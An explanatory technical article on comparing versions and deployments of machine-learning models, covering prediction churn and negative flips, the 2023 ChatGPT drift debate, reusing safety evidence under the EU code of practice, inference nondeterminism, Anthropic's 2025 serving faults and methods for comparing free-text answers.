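Developers replace a model because they want to change something about it, whereas a compiler should leave the model's behaviour unchanged. When the old and new versions disagree, the new version may have corrected a mistake, introduced one, or given a different but acceptable answer, so the tester has to judge each disagreement. The experiment with 21 versions of GCC and LLVM avoided this problem because every correct version had to produce the same checksum.

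### Diff tests at Google

Software engineers face the same difficulty whenever they change a large program. Google engineers call a comparison of the new version with the old one a diff test, also known as back-to-back testing. Gulzar and colleagues found that about two-thirds of the engineers they surveyed used between 1,000 and a million data records as input. Engineers value these tests for catching side effects. One who worked on Google's search engine called them the only sane way to check that a change had left more than 100 other features unaffected.

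A diff test has no clear pass or fail. One engineer wrote that such tests "always require a human to evaluate results". If a change alters every output on purpose, a bug's effect can go unnoticed among the intended differences. Gulzar and colleagues also examined the logs of 282,423 test runs. They give the share that ended with differences as 59.8 per cent in their text but 33.3 per cent in a table, so somebody had differences to explain in at least a third of the runs.

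Some differences in test results are unrelated to the change being tested. One team ran the same program on both sides of the test, and the results still "indicated a significant regression". Comparing a version with itself in this way measures the background noise, and a difference between two versions means little unless it is larger than that noise.

If a differential test finds no differences, the engineers know only that the two versions agreed on the inputs they tried. Winstead and Evans (2003) point out in *Towards Differential Program Analysis* that finding an input on which two related programs differ is undecidable, so no method can do it for every pair of programs.

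### 50 repairs and 30 new mistakes

Prediction churn is the share of inputs on which two models give different answers. For models A and B and inputs x₁, …, xₙ, *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) defines it as

C(A, B) = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[A(xᵢ) ≠ B(xᵢ)],

where 1[…] is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it does not.

A negative flip is an item that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, measure regression by the negative flip rate,

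NFR = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[old(xᵢ) = yᵢ and new(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ],

where yᵢ is the correct answer to item i.

Suppose a new version of a model corrects 50 of the old version's mistakes on 1,000 questions but makes 30 new ones, raising accuracy from 90 to 92 per cent.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 870 | 30 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

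The negative flip rate is 3 per cent. Churn is at least 8 per cent, because 80 answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. It could be as high as 13 per cent if the two versions also give different answers to all 50 questions that both get wrong.

The two accuracy figures alone are a poor guide to the number of negative flips. The new version could have repaired 20 mistakes and made no new ones, or repaired all 100 old mistakes and made 80 new ones. If the two versions made their mistakes independently, the new one would fail on 8 per cent of the 900 questions the old one got right, which is 72. Yan and colleagues divide the actual number of negative flips by this expected number to compare models of different accuracy. Here the result is 30/72, or about 42 per cent.

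A tester without the correct answers can count how many answers changed, but not how many changes are harmful. If these were yes-or-no questions, the tester would see exactly 80 changed answers, but could conclude only that the change in accuracy was somewhere between a fall of 8 percentage points and a rise of 8.

To find out, somebody has to judge only the 80 changed answers, because the other 920 affect both versions equally. In *Launch and Iterate* (2016), Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues describe how developers run both models on as many as a billion unlabelled examples, collect the differences and label some of them. A fixed test set would often contain too few differences. If a change affects one example in 1,000, a test set of 10,000 has only about ten differences, and at least nine of them must be improvements to rule out chance at the 5 per cent level. 59 improvements are enough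 among 100 differences, and 527 are enough among 1,000.

Unnecessary churn makes a real improvement harder to confirm. In the example, two equally good versions would produce 50 or more repairs among 80 changes less than 2 per cent of the time, so the new version is probably better. With 100 repairs and 80 negative flips, accuracy would rise by the same 2 points, but two equally good versions would produce 100 or more repairs among 180 changes about 8 per cent of the time.

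### Training the new version to keep old answers

Models can disagree often even if nobody meant to change their behaviour. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of the image classifier ResNet-152 that differed only in their random starting weights. Both classified 78.3 per cent of the ImageNet test photographs correctly, but they gave different answers for 10.4 per cent. Because the copies are equally accurate, replacing one with the other would fix as many errors as it introduced. The negative flip rate, the share of photographs that only the old copy classified correctly, would therefore be at most 5.2 per cent.

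Cormier and colleagues reduced churn by changing what the new model learns from. For a training example with the correct label y, which is either −1 or 1, let f(x) be the old model's output. The new model's target is

αf(x) + (1 − α)y if the old model was right, and εy if it was wrong.

With α and ε both set to 0.5, an example labelled 1 that the old model scored at 0.6 gets a target of 0.8. If the old model had wrongly scored it at −0.4, the target would be 0.5, which pushes the new model less strongly towards the correct answer.

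The researchers tried this on three data sets with three learning algorithms. Churn fell in all nine cases, by between 14 and 46 per cent, and the new model's accuracy changed by at most 0.4 points. In one case, the chance that 100 labelled differences would confirm the improvement rose from 42.2 to 86.6 per cent. In another, it fell from 41.5 to 16.1 per cent despite the lower churn, because the ratio of repairs to new mistakes had worsened.

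Yan and colleagues targeted negative flips with a form of distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's outputs. Their method penalises the new model for differing from the old one, with a penalty six times as heavy on training images that the old model classified correctly. When they trained ResNet-18 twice, the method reduced the negative flip rate from 6.44 to 2.35 per cent and raised the error rate slightly, from 30.29 to 30.47 per cent. Using the average of 16 networks for each version reduced the negative flip rate to 1.70 per cent, but requires running all 16 on every image.

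Training a new model to avoid new mistakes can also make it correct fewer of the old model's mistakes. When Yan and colleagues replaced ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50, ordinary training gave a negative flip rate of 4.89 per cent and raised accuracy by 4.39 points, so the new model must have corrected the old model's mistakes on 9.28 per cent of the images. With distillation, the negative flip rate was 2.90 per cent and the gain was 3.92 points, which implies corrections on 6.82 per cent. Compared with ordinary training, distillation led to about two fewer new mistakes and about two and a half fewer corrections per 100 images.

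### Negative flips in language models

Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) extended this work to small open language models in *MUSCLE*. For each version of a model, they trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights for one task. Their method, also called MUSCLE, then trains the new version's adapter further. This training pulls the adapter towards the new model's predictions where it predicts the next token of a training text correctly, and towards the old model's where it doesn't. The table shows some results, in per cent, for HellaSwag (a multiple-choice test of language understanding) and GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems).

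| Update and test | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Negative flips | New accuracy with MUSCLE | Negative flips with MUSCLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to Llama 2, HellaSwag | 72.74 | 72.91 | 10.27 | 79.53 | 6.10 |
| Phi 1.5 to Phi 2, HellaSwag | 69.76 | 78.02 | 3.09 | 77.86 | 3.33 |
| Llama 1 to Llama 2, GSM8K | 24.45 | 33.09 | 8.49 | 36.66 | 7.58 |
| Phi 1 to Phi 1.5, GSM8K | 3.41 | 30.02 | 2.01 | 26.99 | 1.97 |

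On HellaSwag, Llama 2 was only 0.17 points more accurate than Llama 1, but about a fifth of the items changed between right and wrong. MUSCLE cut the negative flips in this update by 40 per cent, its best result. By one estimate, roughly 60 per cent of that reduction came from the rise in accuracy, since a model that makes fewer mistakes tends to make fewer new ones. If the negative flip rate had stayed at the same fraction of the value expected under Yan and colleagues' calculation, it would still have fallen to about 7.8 per cent.

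MUSCLE helped least when the new model was much better than the old one. Phi 1 solved so few GSM8K problems that it had little worth preserving, and imitating it made Phi 1.5 less accurate.

Echterhoff and colleagues also count changes from one wrong answer to another, because users may have learned to work around the old mistakes. For summaries of conversations, they count any fall in a word-overlap score as a negative flip. By this measure, 48.96 per cent of summaries got worse in the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2. This figure does not show that Llama 2 was worse overall, because two equally good models would also score close to 50 per cent, with each equally likely to score higher on a given summary.

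*Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) tries to predict which answers will change when a model is retrained. It trains a second model on a random resample of the training data and treats any answer on which the two models disagree as unstable. On all eight data sets, this worked better than using the first model's own uncertainty. The method requires an additional training run, which is practical for a small scientific model but not for a large language model.

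*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) sets a limit on the negative flip rate. Its method, ReFrain, lets a model that answers questions about images decline to answer. The aim is to decline as many unanswerable questions as possible while losing no more than a set share of the model's previously correct answers. The model can only give its old answer or decline, so it cannot replace a right answer with a wrong one.

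### ChatGPT and the 500 prime numbers

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT. One test had 500 questions on whether a number, such as 17,077, is prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4 to 86.8 per cent. In *Fortune*, Confino (2023) reported that the share of correct answers ChatGPT gave to a simple mathematics problem had fallen from 98 to 2 per cent.

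All 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a program would have scored 100 per cent by always answering "yes" and 0 by always answering "no". Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, therefore tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. They found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. The March version of GPT-4 often listed the divisors it needed to check but did not check them. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four versions were equally bad at the task, and that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but its abilities had not.

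Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers to their test. GPT-4's accuracy on the new test fell from 84.0 per cent in March to 51.1 per cent in June, a much smaller drop. Always answering "prime" or always answering "composite" would score 50 per cent on an even mix of the two, so the critics' explanation fits the June result but fits the March result less well. The choice of numbers may explain the weaker fit in March, because Narayanan and Kapoor had left out composites with a factor below 30, which are the easiest to recognise.

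The study also tested whether the models could write working code for 50 easy programming problems. The researchers submitted each reply, unedited, to a website that runs and tests code. The share of GPT-4's replies that passed fell from 52 per cent in March to 10 per cent in June. But the June version had started putting three backquotes before and after its code, which chat programs use to format code for display. The website treated these marks as part of the program and rejected it. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the March score stayed at 52 per cent and the June score rose to 70 per cent, so the code itself had improved.

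Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the first result counted an attempt to be helpful against the new version. Chen and colleagues replied that they had requested "the code only" in the prompt, an instruction the March version followed and the June version did not. Both points are fair, because the change makes no difference to a person reading the reply in a chat window but breaks software that runs the reply directly.

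Formatting can also make a new version look better than it is. In another test, software built with the LangChain framework used the models to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. GPT-4's score rose from 1.2 to 37.8 per cent between March and June. In one example, the March version found the right answer but failed because it did not use the format the software required.

Other parts of the study compared the versions more carefully. On 1,506 opinion-poll questions, which have no correct answers, GPT-3.5 changed 27 per cent of its answers between March and June. The study also ran each version twice. The March version gave different answers in its two runs on 2.8 per cent of the questions and the June version on 7.0 per cent, so chance explains only a small part of the change.

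On a medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6 to 82.4 per cent, and 12.2 per cent of its answers changed. Negative flips therefore outnumbered repairs by 4.2 per cent of the questions, so the negative flip rate was between 4.2 per cent, if there were no repairs, and 8.2 per cent, if every change was between right and wrong. The published figures do not include a repeat run for the exam, so some of these flips may be due to chance.

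### Carrying safety evidence over to a new version

Developers who have thoroughly tested one version of a model need to know how much of the test results still apply to the next. A safety argument explains why a system is safe enough to use and gives the evidence for each step. Such an argument can use a comparison of the two versions to connect evidence about the old one to a claim about the new one.

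Suppose earlier tests show that the old version gives an unsafe answer to at most a share p of a certain kind of prompt. A comparison then shows that the two versions behave differently on at most a share q of the same kind. Whenever the new version gives an unsafe answer, either the old version did so too or the two versions differ. It follows that

share of unsafe answers from the new version ≤ p + q.

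If the old version is unsafe on 1 in 1,000 prompts and the tester finds no relevant difference between the versions on 3,000 random prompts, then the rate of relevant differences is probably below 1 in 1,000, so the new version is probably unsafe on fewer than 2 in 1,000 prompts. Nobody has to judge every new answer for safety, as long as the comparison rule always counts a safe answer and an unsafe one as different.

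This limit is useful only if the versions rarely differ. In the example with 1,000 questions, the old version's error rate was 10 per cent, and 8 per cent of the answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The limit on the new version's error rate is therefore 18 per cent, while the actual rate is 8 per cent. The limit also does not apply to other kinds of prompt, such as new ways of tricking the model into unsafe behaviour.

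Evidence that the old model could not do something may not apply to its replacement. For example, a developer may have considered the old model safe partly because it was too weak to plan a cyberattack. A more capable successor might be able to plan one even if it answered all the ordinary prompts in the same way. The developer would have to test that ability again, although the evidence about ordinary prompts might still apply.

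The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI has rules for this situation. Its Safety and Security chapter (2025) lets a developer treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to a particular risk. The reference must have been on the market before the chapter's publication, or have completed a full assessment that found its risks acceptable. The developer must also know enough about how the reference works and what it can do, and have no other good reason to think that its risks are unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

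1. The developer does not foresee any materially different way in which the risk could arise.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard small gains in ability that do not materially increase the risk.
3. The developer knows of no difference between the models, including in their safeguards, that is likely to increase the risk materially, and has no other good reason to expect an increase.

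A higher score counts against the new model, because greater ability could make it more dangerous. The developer must also allow a safety margin for measurement errors and missing information. The chapter applies these comparisons to single versions of a model, so a version with different tools or weaker safeguards needs its own comparison.

Under Measure 1.2 of the chapter, developers need not repeat any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate. If a model qualifies as similarly safe or safer, its developer also does not have to publish summaries of the safety framework and the report on the model, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* adds that the developer may skip independent external evaluation.

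The second condition compares total scores, which can hide many changes. The two copies of ResNet-152 had equal accuracy but differed on about one photograph in ten. The third condition might catch such differences, but only if the developer knows about them. A developer who already has both models' benchmark answers could compare them item by item to look for unknown differences, with almost no extra work.

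## The same language model on different servers, 2023 to 2026

A model's answers can also change when its weights stay the same but the software that serves it to users, the number format, or the chips differ. A disagreement should then indicate a fault in the infrastructure.

In April 2024, users complained that Anthropic's model Claude 3 had got worse since its launch. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied, in a comment reproduced by the blogger Simon Willison, that the company could see no way for the model to have changed, because tens of thousands of identical servers loaded the same unchanging file and ran the same software. Seventeen months later, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (Anthropic, 2025) described three infrastructure faults that had made Claude's answers worse. Such faults are hard to find because servers without faults can also give different answers.

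### How rounding changes a word

A language model gives each candidate token a score, and the token probabilities come from these scores. If the user sets the "temperature" to zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score. This removes the random choice, yet the same prompt often still produces different text because rounding depends on the order of additions, as it does in deep learning libraries.

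Many servers use bf16, a 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits. Between 16 and 32, it can represent only multiples of 0.125. Suppose the token "large" has a score of 16.125, and "big" has a score of 16 plus four contributions of 0.06, which is exactly 16.24.

| Order of additions for "big" | Score of "big" | Score of "large" | Token chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start with 16, then add each 0.06 | 16 | 16.125 | "large" |
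| Add the four 0.06s together, then add 16 | 16.25 | 16.125 | "big" |

In the first row, every addition gives 16.06, which rounds back to 16. If these were the only two candidates, "big" would have a probability of 47 per cent in the first row and 53 per cent in the second. This difference hardly matters if the software picks tokens at random, but at temperature zero it changes the word and perhaps the rest of the text. Chips usually keep more digits than this while adding, which makes the errors smaller, but a model calculates a huge number of sums for every token.

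### One thousand answers about Richard Feynman

The order of additions varies because servers process several users' requests together, in a batch. A kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on a chip, divides the work according to the batch size. In a large batch, each of the chip's cores can calculate whole sums by itself. In a small one, some cores would be idle, so the kernel splits each sum among several cores and then adds the partial results. One user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server.

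In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed that, contrary to a popular explanation, cores finishing in an unpredictable order are not the main cause of differing outputs. Running a language model normally involves no operation whose result depends on which core finishes first, and a server that receives exactly the same batch of requests returns identical outputs.

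The lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time, and got 80 different texts. All were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace. Then 992 of the answers continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City", both of which are true. The most common text accounted for only 78 of the 1,000 answers, so two answers picked at random would have differed at least 92 per cent of the time, with no change to the weights or the prompt. A tester who compared final texts from two servers would therefore have learned almost nothing from a disagreement.

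The lab's remedy is batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. The hardest operation to convert was attention, in which the model combines information from all the earlier tokens. An ordinary kernel might divide 1,000 earlier tokens into four pieces of 250 for one batch and into a different number of pieces for another. The new kernel fixes the size of the pieces. If that size is 256, the 1,000 tokens always divide into three full pieces and a last piece of 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

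The batch-invariant kernels made the server slower. On a smaller model, the standard version of vLLM, a widely used serving program, took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds. After the lab improved the attention kernel, it took 42 seconds, about 60 per cent longer than the standard version. The lab had not tried hard to optimise the code, so the running time could fall further.

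Batch invariance makes one set-up repeatable, but a different chip or software version may still round differently. Number format alone can also change an answer. In *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used their tool PrecisionDiff to find prompts that a model refused in one format and answered harmfully in another.

### Three faults at once

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's graphics processors and Google's TPUs, and aims to give users the same quality on each. In August and September 2025, three faults overlapped.

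| Fault | Models affected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4, from 5 August | The fault affected 0.8 per cent of requests at first and 16 per cent in the worst hour |
| Wrong configuration on TPU servers | Opus 4 and 4.1, 25 to 28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August to 2 September | Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and code had obvious syntax errors |
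| Compiler bug in choosing tokens | Haiku 3.5, and probably Opus 3 and some of Sonnet 4, from late August | The most probable token sometimes disappeared from the candidates |

The routing fault sent ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had configured for an upcoming version with a million-token context window. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company distributed requests among its servers made the fault much more common. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first, so some users got a series of poor answers while others noticed nothing. About 30 per cent of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong server.

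The configuration fault came from an optimisation that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September and added a test for unexpected characters to its release process. This kind of fault is relatively easy to test for, because a Thai greeting in the middle of an English answer is almost always wrong, and a tester can detect it without a correct answer or a second server to compare it with.

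### How the most probable token disappeared

To avoid producing nonsense, Claude's software ranks the possible tokens by probability and chooses from the top ones, keeping just enough for their probabilities to total, typically, 99 or 99.9 per cent. Ranking is slow when a model is spread over dozens of chips. Anthropic therefore used an operation called approximate top-k, which quickly finds the k most probable tokens and should make mistakes only among the least probable of them.

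In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. The model calculated probabilities in bf16, but XLA, the compiler that translated the program for TPUs, ran some operations in the more precise float32 format to save time. As a result, operations that should have agreed on the top token could disagree. Suppose one operation finds that the highest score is 20.05, and another keeps only tokens that score at least that much. If the second operation uses scores in bf16, which rounds 20.05 to 20, it drops the top token. Anthropic added a workaround.

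On 26 August 2025, the company released a rewrite that addressed the precision mismatch and removed the workaround, which seemed unnecessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in approximate top-k, which returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. If three tokens have probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 per cent and the software drops the first, it will choose the second about 67 per cent of the time.

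The bug was hard to reproduce because its behaviour changed with the operations that ran before and after it, and with whether engineers had switched on debugging tools. The same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next. The engineers isolated the fault in a short program, which Anthropic reports gave the right result on a CPU. They sent the program to the XLA team and switched Claude to an exact top-k operation, which no longer had a large speed penalty.

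The output of top-k has a precise definition, unlike a chatbot's answer, so a tester can check it by sorting the whole list. For the approximate version, the tester must allow mistakes near the bottom of the ranking but none at the top. In *Systematically generating tests that would have caught Anthropic's top‑K bug*, Theorem Labs derived such tests from the definition alone, without using Anthropic's short program, though by then everyone knew which operation to test. Roune, who led software development for an earlier generation of TPUs, thinks the operation was new and had not been tested enough. In an earlier project, Roune had proposed that the testers write a reference backend, a second implementation of every operation in the compiler.

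### Why the evaluations missed the faults

Anthropic normally checks a change with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements and spot checks, and releases it to a small group first. These steps did not reveal the problems that users were reporting. Anthropic attributes this to its reliance on noisy evaluations and to Claude's ability to often recover from a single mistake.

A benchmark can easily miss such a fault. Suppose a model normally gets 90 per cent of 1,000 questions right, and a fault affects 0.8 per cent of requests and spoils half of those answers. The expected score falls by less than 0.4 points, while chance alone typically moves it by about one point. If the fault affected 16 per cent of requests, the score would fall by about seven points. Engineers would notice that, but only if the benchmark's questions passed through the same routing system as users' requests.

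User reports were therefore important, but they were confusing because each fault caused different symptoms on different platforms. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but the engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's routing change. Anthropic's public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), credits detailed user reports with helping to isolate the faults. Such reports led the company to reverse the top-k change for Opus 3 on 12 September. It also reversed the change for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it could not reproduce the bug there.

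Anthropic then developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and decided to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users. Known faults help in choosing such evaluations, because an evaluation that gives the broken and repaired versions the same score will not detect the next fault of that kind.

Worse answers can come from the products built around a model as well as from the servers that run it. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026), Anthropic traced another series of complaints to three changes in Claude Code and two related products. The company had quickly established that its API, through which other programs use the model directly, was working normally, so it could look for the cause in those products.

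### Comparing probabilities on a fixed text

Engineers can keep two texts from drifting apart by fixing the text in advance. One server writes an answer. A second server then reads the same answer and calculates the probability it would have given to each token, always with the same preceding tokens. If aₜ is the token at position t and sₜ is everything before it, the gap between the servers is

δₜ = log p₂(aₜ | sₜ) − log p₁(aₜ | sₜ).

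The gap is 0 if the two probabilities are equal. If the first server gives a token a probability of 0.50 and the second gives it 0.45, the gap is about −0.105. An answer of 1,000 tokens provides 1,000 comparisons, which can show a shift in the probabilities too small to change any word.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports such gaps between serving software and training software that ran the same model, Qwen3-8B. In one sentence, the probabilities were nearly identical at most positions, but after "The problem states", the serving software chose "that", while the training software gave a probability of 56 per cent to a colon followed by a blank line. In an experiment with a smaller model, the average gap in natural log probability was small, but the largest was close to 1, so one probability was about 2.7 times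 the other. A strict limit on the gap at any single token would therefore raise false alarms, and the average is a better sign of a general fault.

The comparison covers only the next token after a given text. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the comparison does not correct for how likely each program was to produce the preceding text.

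### Checking fast software against a trusted version

*A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected 929 bugs from five serving programs and identified 28 root causes. According to *Beyond Microservices* (2026), more than 35 per cent of these bugs caused wrong outputs, hangs or other problems instead of a crash. Disagreements between servers may also come from how someone set up the software. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) examined 705 failures reported by users of open models. In 239 of them, the model ran but did not work correctly, and the most common causes were the user's software environment and configuration.

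*Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines 70 resolved cases in which vLLM or a similar program, SGLang, gave worse answers without any error message. About 31 per cent of the causes were in the serving program's general code, 26 per cent in its description of a particular model, and 24 per cent in kernels. The other 19 per cent were purely numerical, with no mistake in the program's logic. In one case, vLLM applied a form of attention wrongly in Google's Gemma 3 model, and accuracy on the HellaSwag test dropped by nearly 30 per cent. Developers spent months pursuing wrong explanations. On a question about the price of a sandwich order, vLLM gave $100, while a trusted library from Hugging Face gave the correct total of $29.

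Developers had compared the faulty program with another one in about half of the 70 cases, usually by hand. Ekka automates the work in four steps:

1. Language model agents match the parts of the two programs that do the same job. This can be difficult, because vLLM merges some calculations that Hugging Face's library keeps separate.
2. Ekka runs both programs on the same prompts and records the output of each part.
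3. The agents write code that rearranges the recorded numbers so that they line up.
4. Ekka calculates an error ratio for each part and looks for the earliest one from which the ratio stays high.

The error ratio is

R = ‖X_T − Y_R‖ / (‖X_R − Y_R‖ + ε),

where X_T is the output of the program under test, X_R is the output of the reference program in the same low-precision format, Y_R is the reference's output in full precision, and ε again prevents division by zero. The bottom of the fraction measures how much error rounding alone causes. Suppose the full-precision value is 2.00 and the low-precision reference gives 2.01. A tested output of 1.98 has a ratio of about 2, which may be harmless, but an output of 2.50 has a ratio of about 50. CRADLE also searched for the layer where two backends diverge, but it did not measure the normal rounding error at each layer, as Ekka does.

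On a set of real faults, Ekka found the cause at the first attempt in 80 per cent of cases and within five attempts in 88 per cent, at an average cost of about $30 per case. It also found the causes of four new faults, all of which developers confirmed.

### When training and serving software disagree

Small numerical differences between two programs can harm a model's training even when neither program has a bug. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a scoring procedure rewards the good ones, and training makes the tokens in those answers more probable. Developers usually generate the answers with fast serving software and update the weights with separate training software. The training calculations rely on both programs giving each token the same probability.

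VeXact, from the same team as the Qwen3-8B comparison, was built to test whether the mismatch matters. It generates answers with exactly the same arithmetic as the training software. The team trained a model with 30 billion parameters in two ways that differed only in whether VeXact or vLLM generated the answers. With vLLM, the average reward rose at first, then fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280. With VeXact, it reached 0.753. In another experiment, the team checked whether each update moved token probabilities in the intended direction. With vLLM, 17.3 per cent moved the wrong way, compared with none with VeXact.

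Thinking Machines Lab also found that training collapsed when it ignored the mismatch and succeeded when both programs gave identical numbers. Training went equally smoothly when the lab kept the mismatch but corrected for it by weighting each token according to the ratio of its two probabilities.

They can also reduce the divergence. *FP8-RL* (2026) cites evidence that replacing bf16 with fp16, another 16-bit format, in both programs greatly reduces it. The fp16 format covers a narrower range of numbers but has 11 significant binary digits instead of eight. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a system that uses a single program and a single copy of the weights for both tasks. Training and answering still use different kernels, which leaves some difference, so the system calculates the final token scores in float32 for both.

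A numerical mismatch is easy to confuse with the effect of outdated weights, because many systems keep generating answers with an old copy of the weights while training updates the model. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the two by how they change over time. The gap from old weights grows with the size of the update, while the numerical gap stays roughly constant. To measure only the numerical gap, a tester must first make sure that both programs have loaded the same version of the weights.

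## Free text and the missing single right answer, 2023 to 2026

Two servers running the same weights should give each token the same probability, so engineers can treat a large gap as a fault. Two versions of a model have different weights, and nothing specifies exactly what either should write in reply to an open-ended prompt. Suppose a tester sends both versions the request "In one sentence, recommend a planet to look at through a small telescope." The old version answers, "Saturn, because a small telescope shows its rings." The new version might give any of these answers:

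| New version's answer | Kind of answer | Same text? | Same meaning? | Names a planet? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Try Saturn, since even a small telescope shows its rings." | Paraphrase | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Jupiter, because a small telescope shows its four largest moons." | Different but acceptable | No | No | Yes |
| "Mars, because a small telescope shows its rings." | Factual error, as Mars has no rings | No | No | Yes |
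| "I can't recommend one, because telescopes can damage your eyes." | Refusal | No | No | No |

Exact comparison flags all four, although the paraphrase changes nothing that matters to the user. Majority voting cannot separate faults from acceptable differences either. If seven of ten models recommend Saturn, two Jupiter and one Mars, voting rules out Jupiter along with Mars. Whether the refusal is a fault depends on what the developers want the model to do, which testers cannot learn from other models' answers.

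Most of the conditions that made differential testing work for compilers are missing here. No standard defines the right answer to the telescope prompt, and many answers are acceptable, so the tester needs a comparison rule that ignores harmless differences. Random sampling and rounding can also change a model's answer from one run to the next. The old version might recommend Jupiter on the next run, so one pair of different answers does not show that the versions differ.

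### Grouping answers by meaning

Two answers have the same meaning if each entails the other, so that neither can be true while the other is false. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used this rule to find questions on which a model gives arbitrary wrong answers. They sampled ten answers to each question and had a language model, or a smaller model trained to recognise entailment, group them by meaning. They then calculated the semantic entropy,

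H = −Σ p(c) log p(c),

where p(c) is the probability of an answer with meaning c. If all ten answers mean the same, H is 0. If they split evenly between two meanings, it is 0.69.

Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, a wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a right one about 79 per cent of the time. The figure was 69 per cent for entropy based on wording, and would be 50 per cent for guessing. Semantic entropy misses errors that a model makes consistently, because these have low entropy.

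A tester can group the answers of two model versions in the same way, but the entailment rule is often too strict. When Farquhar and colleagues asked when a television service had started, the rule separated "1998" from "1 October 1998". *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) describes a case where two correct descriptions of mammals fail the entailment test because one adds "like humans and dogs". In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), entailment-based groupings scored between 0.61 and 0.89 on three measures of agreement with a person's grouping, where 1 is perfect.

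In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026), Hoche, Guimard and Franchi tested several comparison rules on sets of 1,000 pairs of answers. Entailment models gave pairs of correct answers with very different lengths an average similarity of only 0.29. But sentence encoders, which turn a text into a list of numbers that represents its content, gave an average similarity of 0.91 to pairs that contradicted each other on the key fact, because the rest of the wording was the same. An encoder would probably rate "Mars, because a small telescope shows its rings" as very close to the old answer about Saturn.

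Hoche and colleagues trained an encoder that processes each answer together with the question, and it improved existing methods in 120 of 126 settings. They built their training data on the assumption that all correct answers to a question mean the same thing. That is reasonable for "What is the capital of France?" but false for the telescope prompt, where Saturn and Jupiter are both correct.

Long answers are even harder to compare, because two passages may agree on some points and differ on others. Farquhar and colleagues found that a resampled sentence in a GPT-4 biography might describe the person's family one time and profession the next. They therefore split each biography into single claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and compared the answers to those questions. Even with a perfect grouping, the tester would still have to decide which differences are errors, since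 both the harmless answer about Jupiter and the false one about Mars would be grouped as "different".

### A language model as the judge

To decide which differences matter, developers often have another language model, called a judge, read both answers and pick the better one. A good judge will probably recognise that Mars has no rings. But using a judge adds a fallible oracle to a method that was attractive because it needed none.

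Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, the newest from March 2026. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the label in 96.4 per cent of cases and the older GPT-4o in 66.7 per cent. On MT-Bench, where experts had chosen the answer they preferred, all the judges scored between 78.8 and 85.1 per cent.

Some of this agreement is luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

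κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

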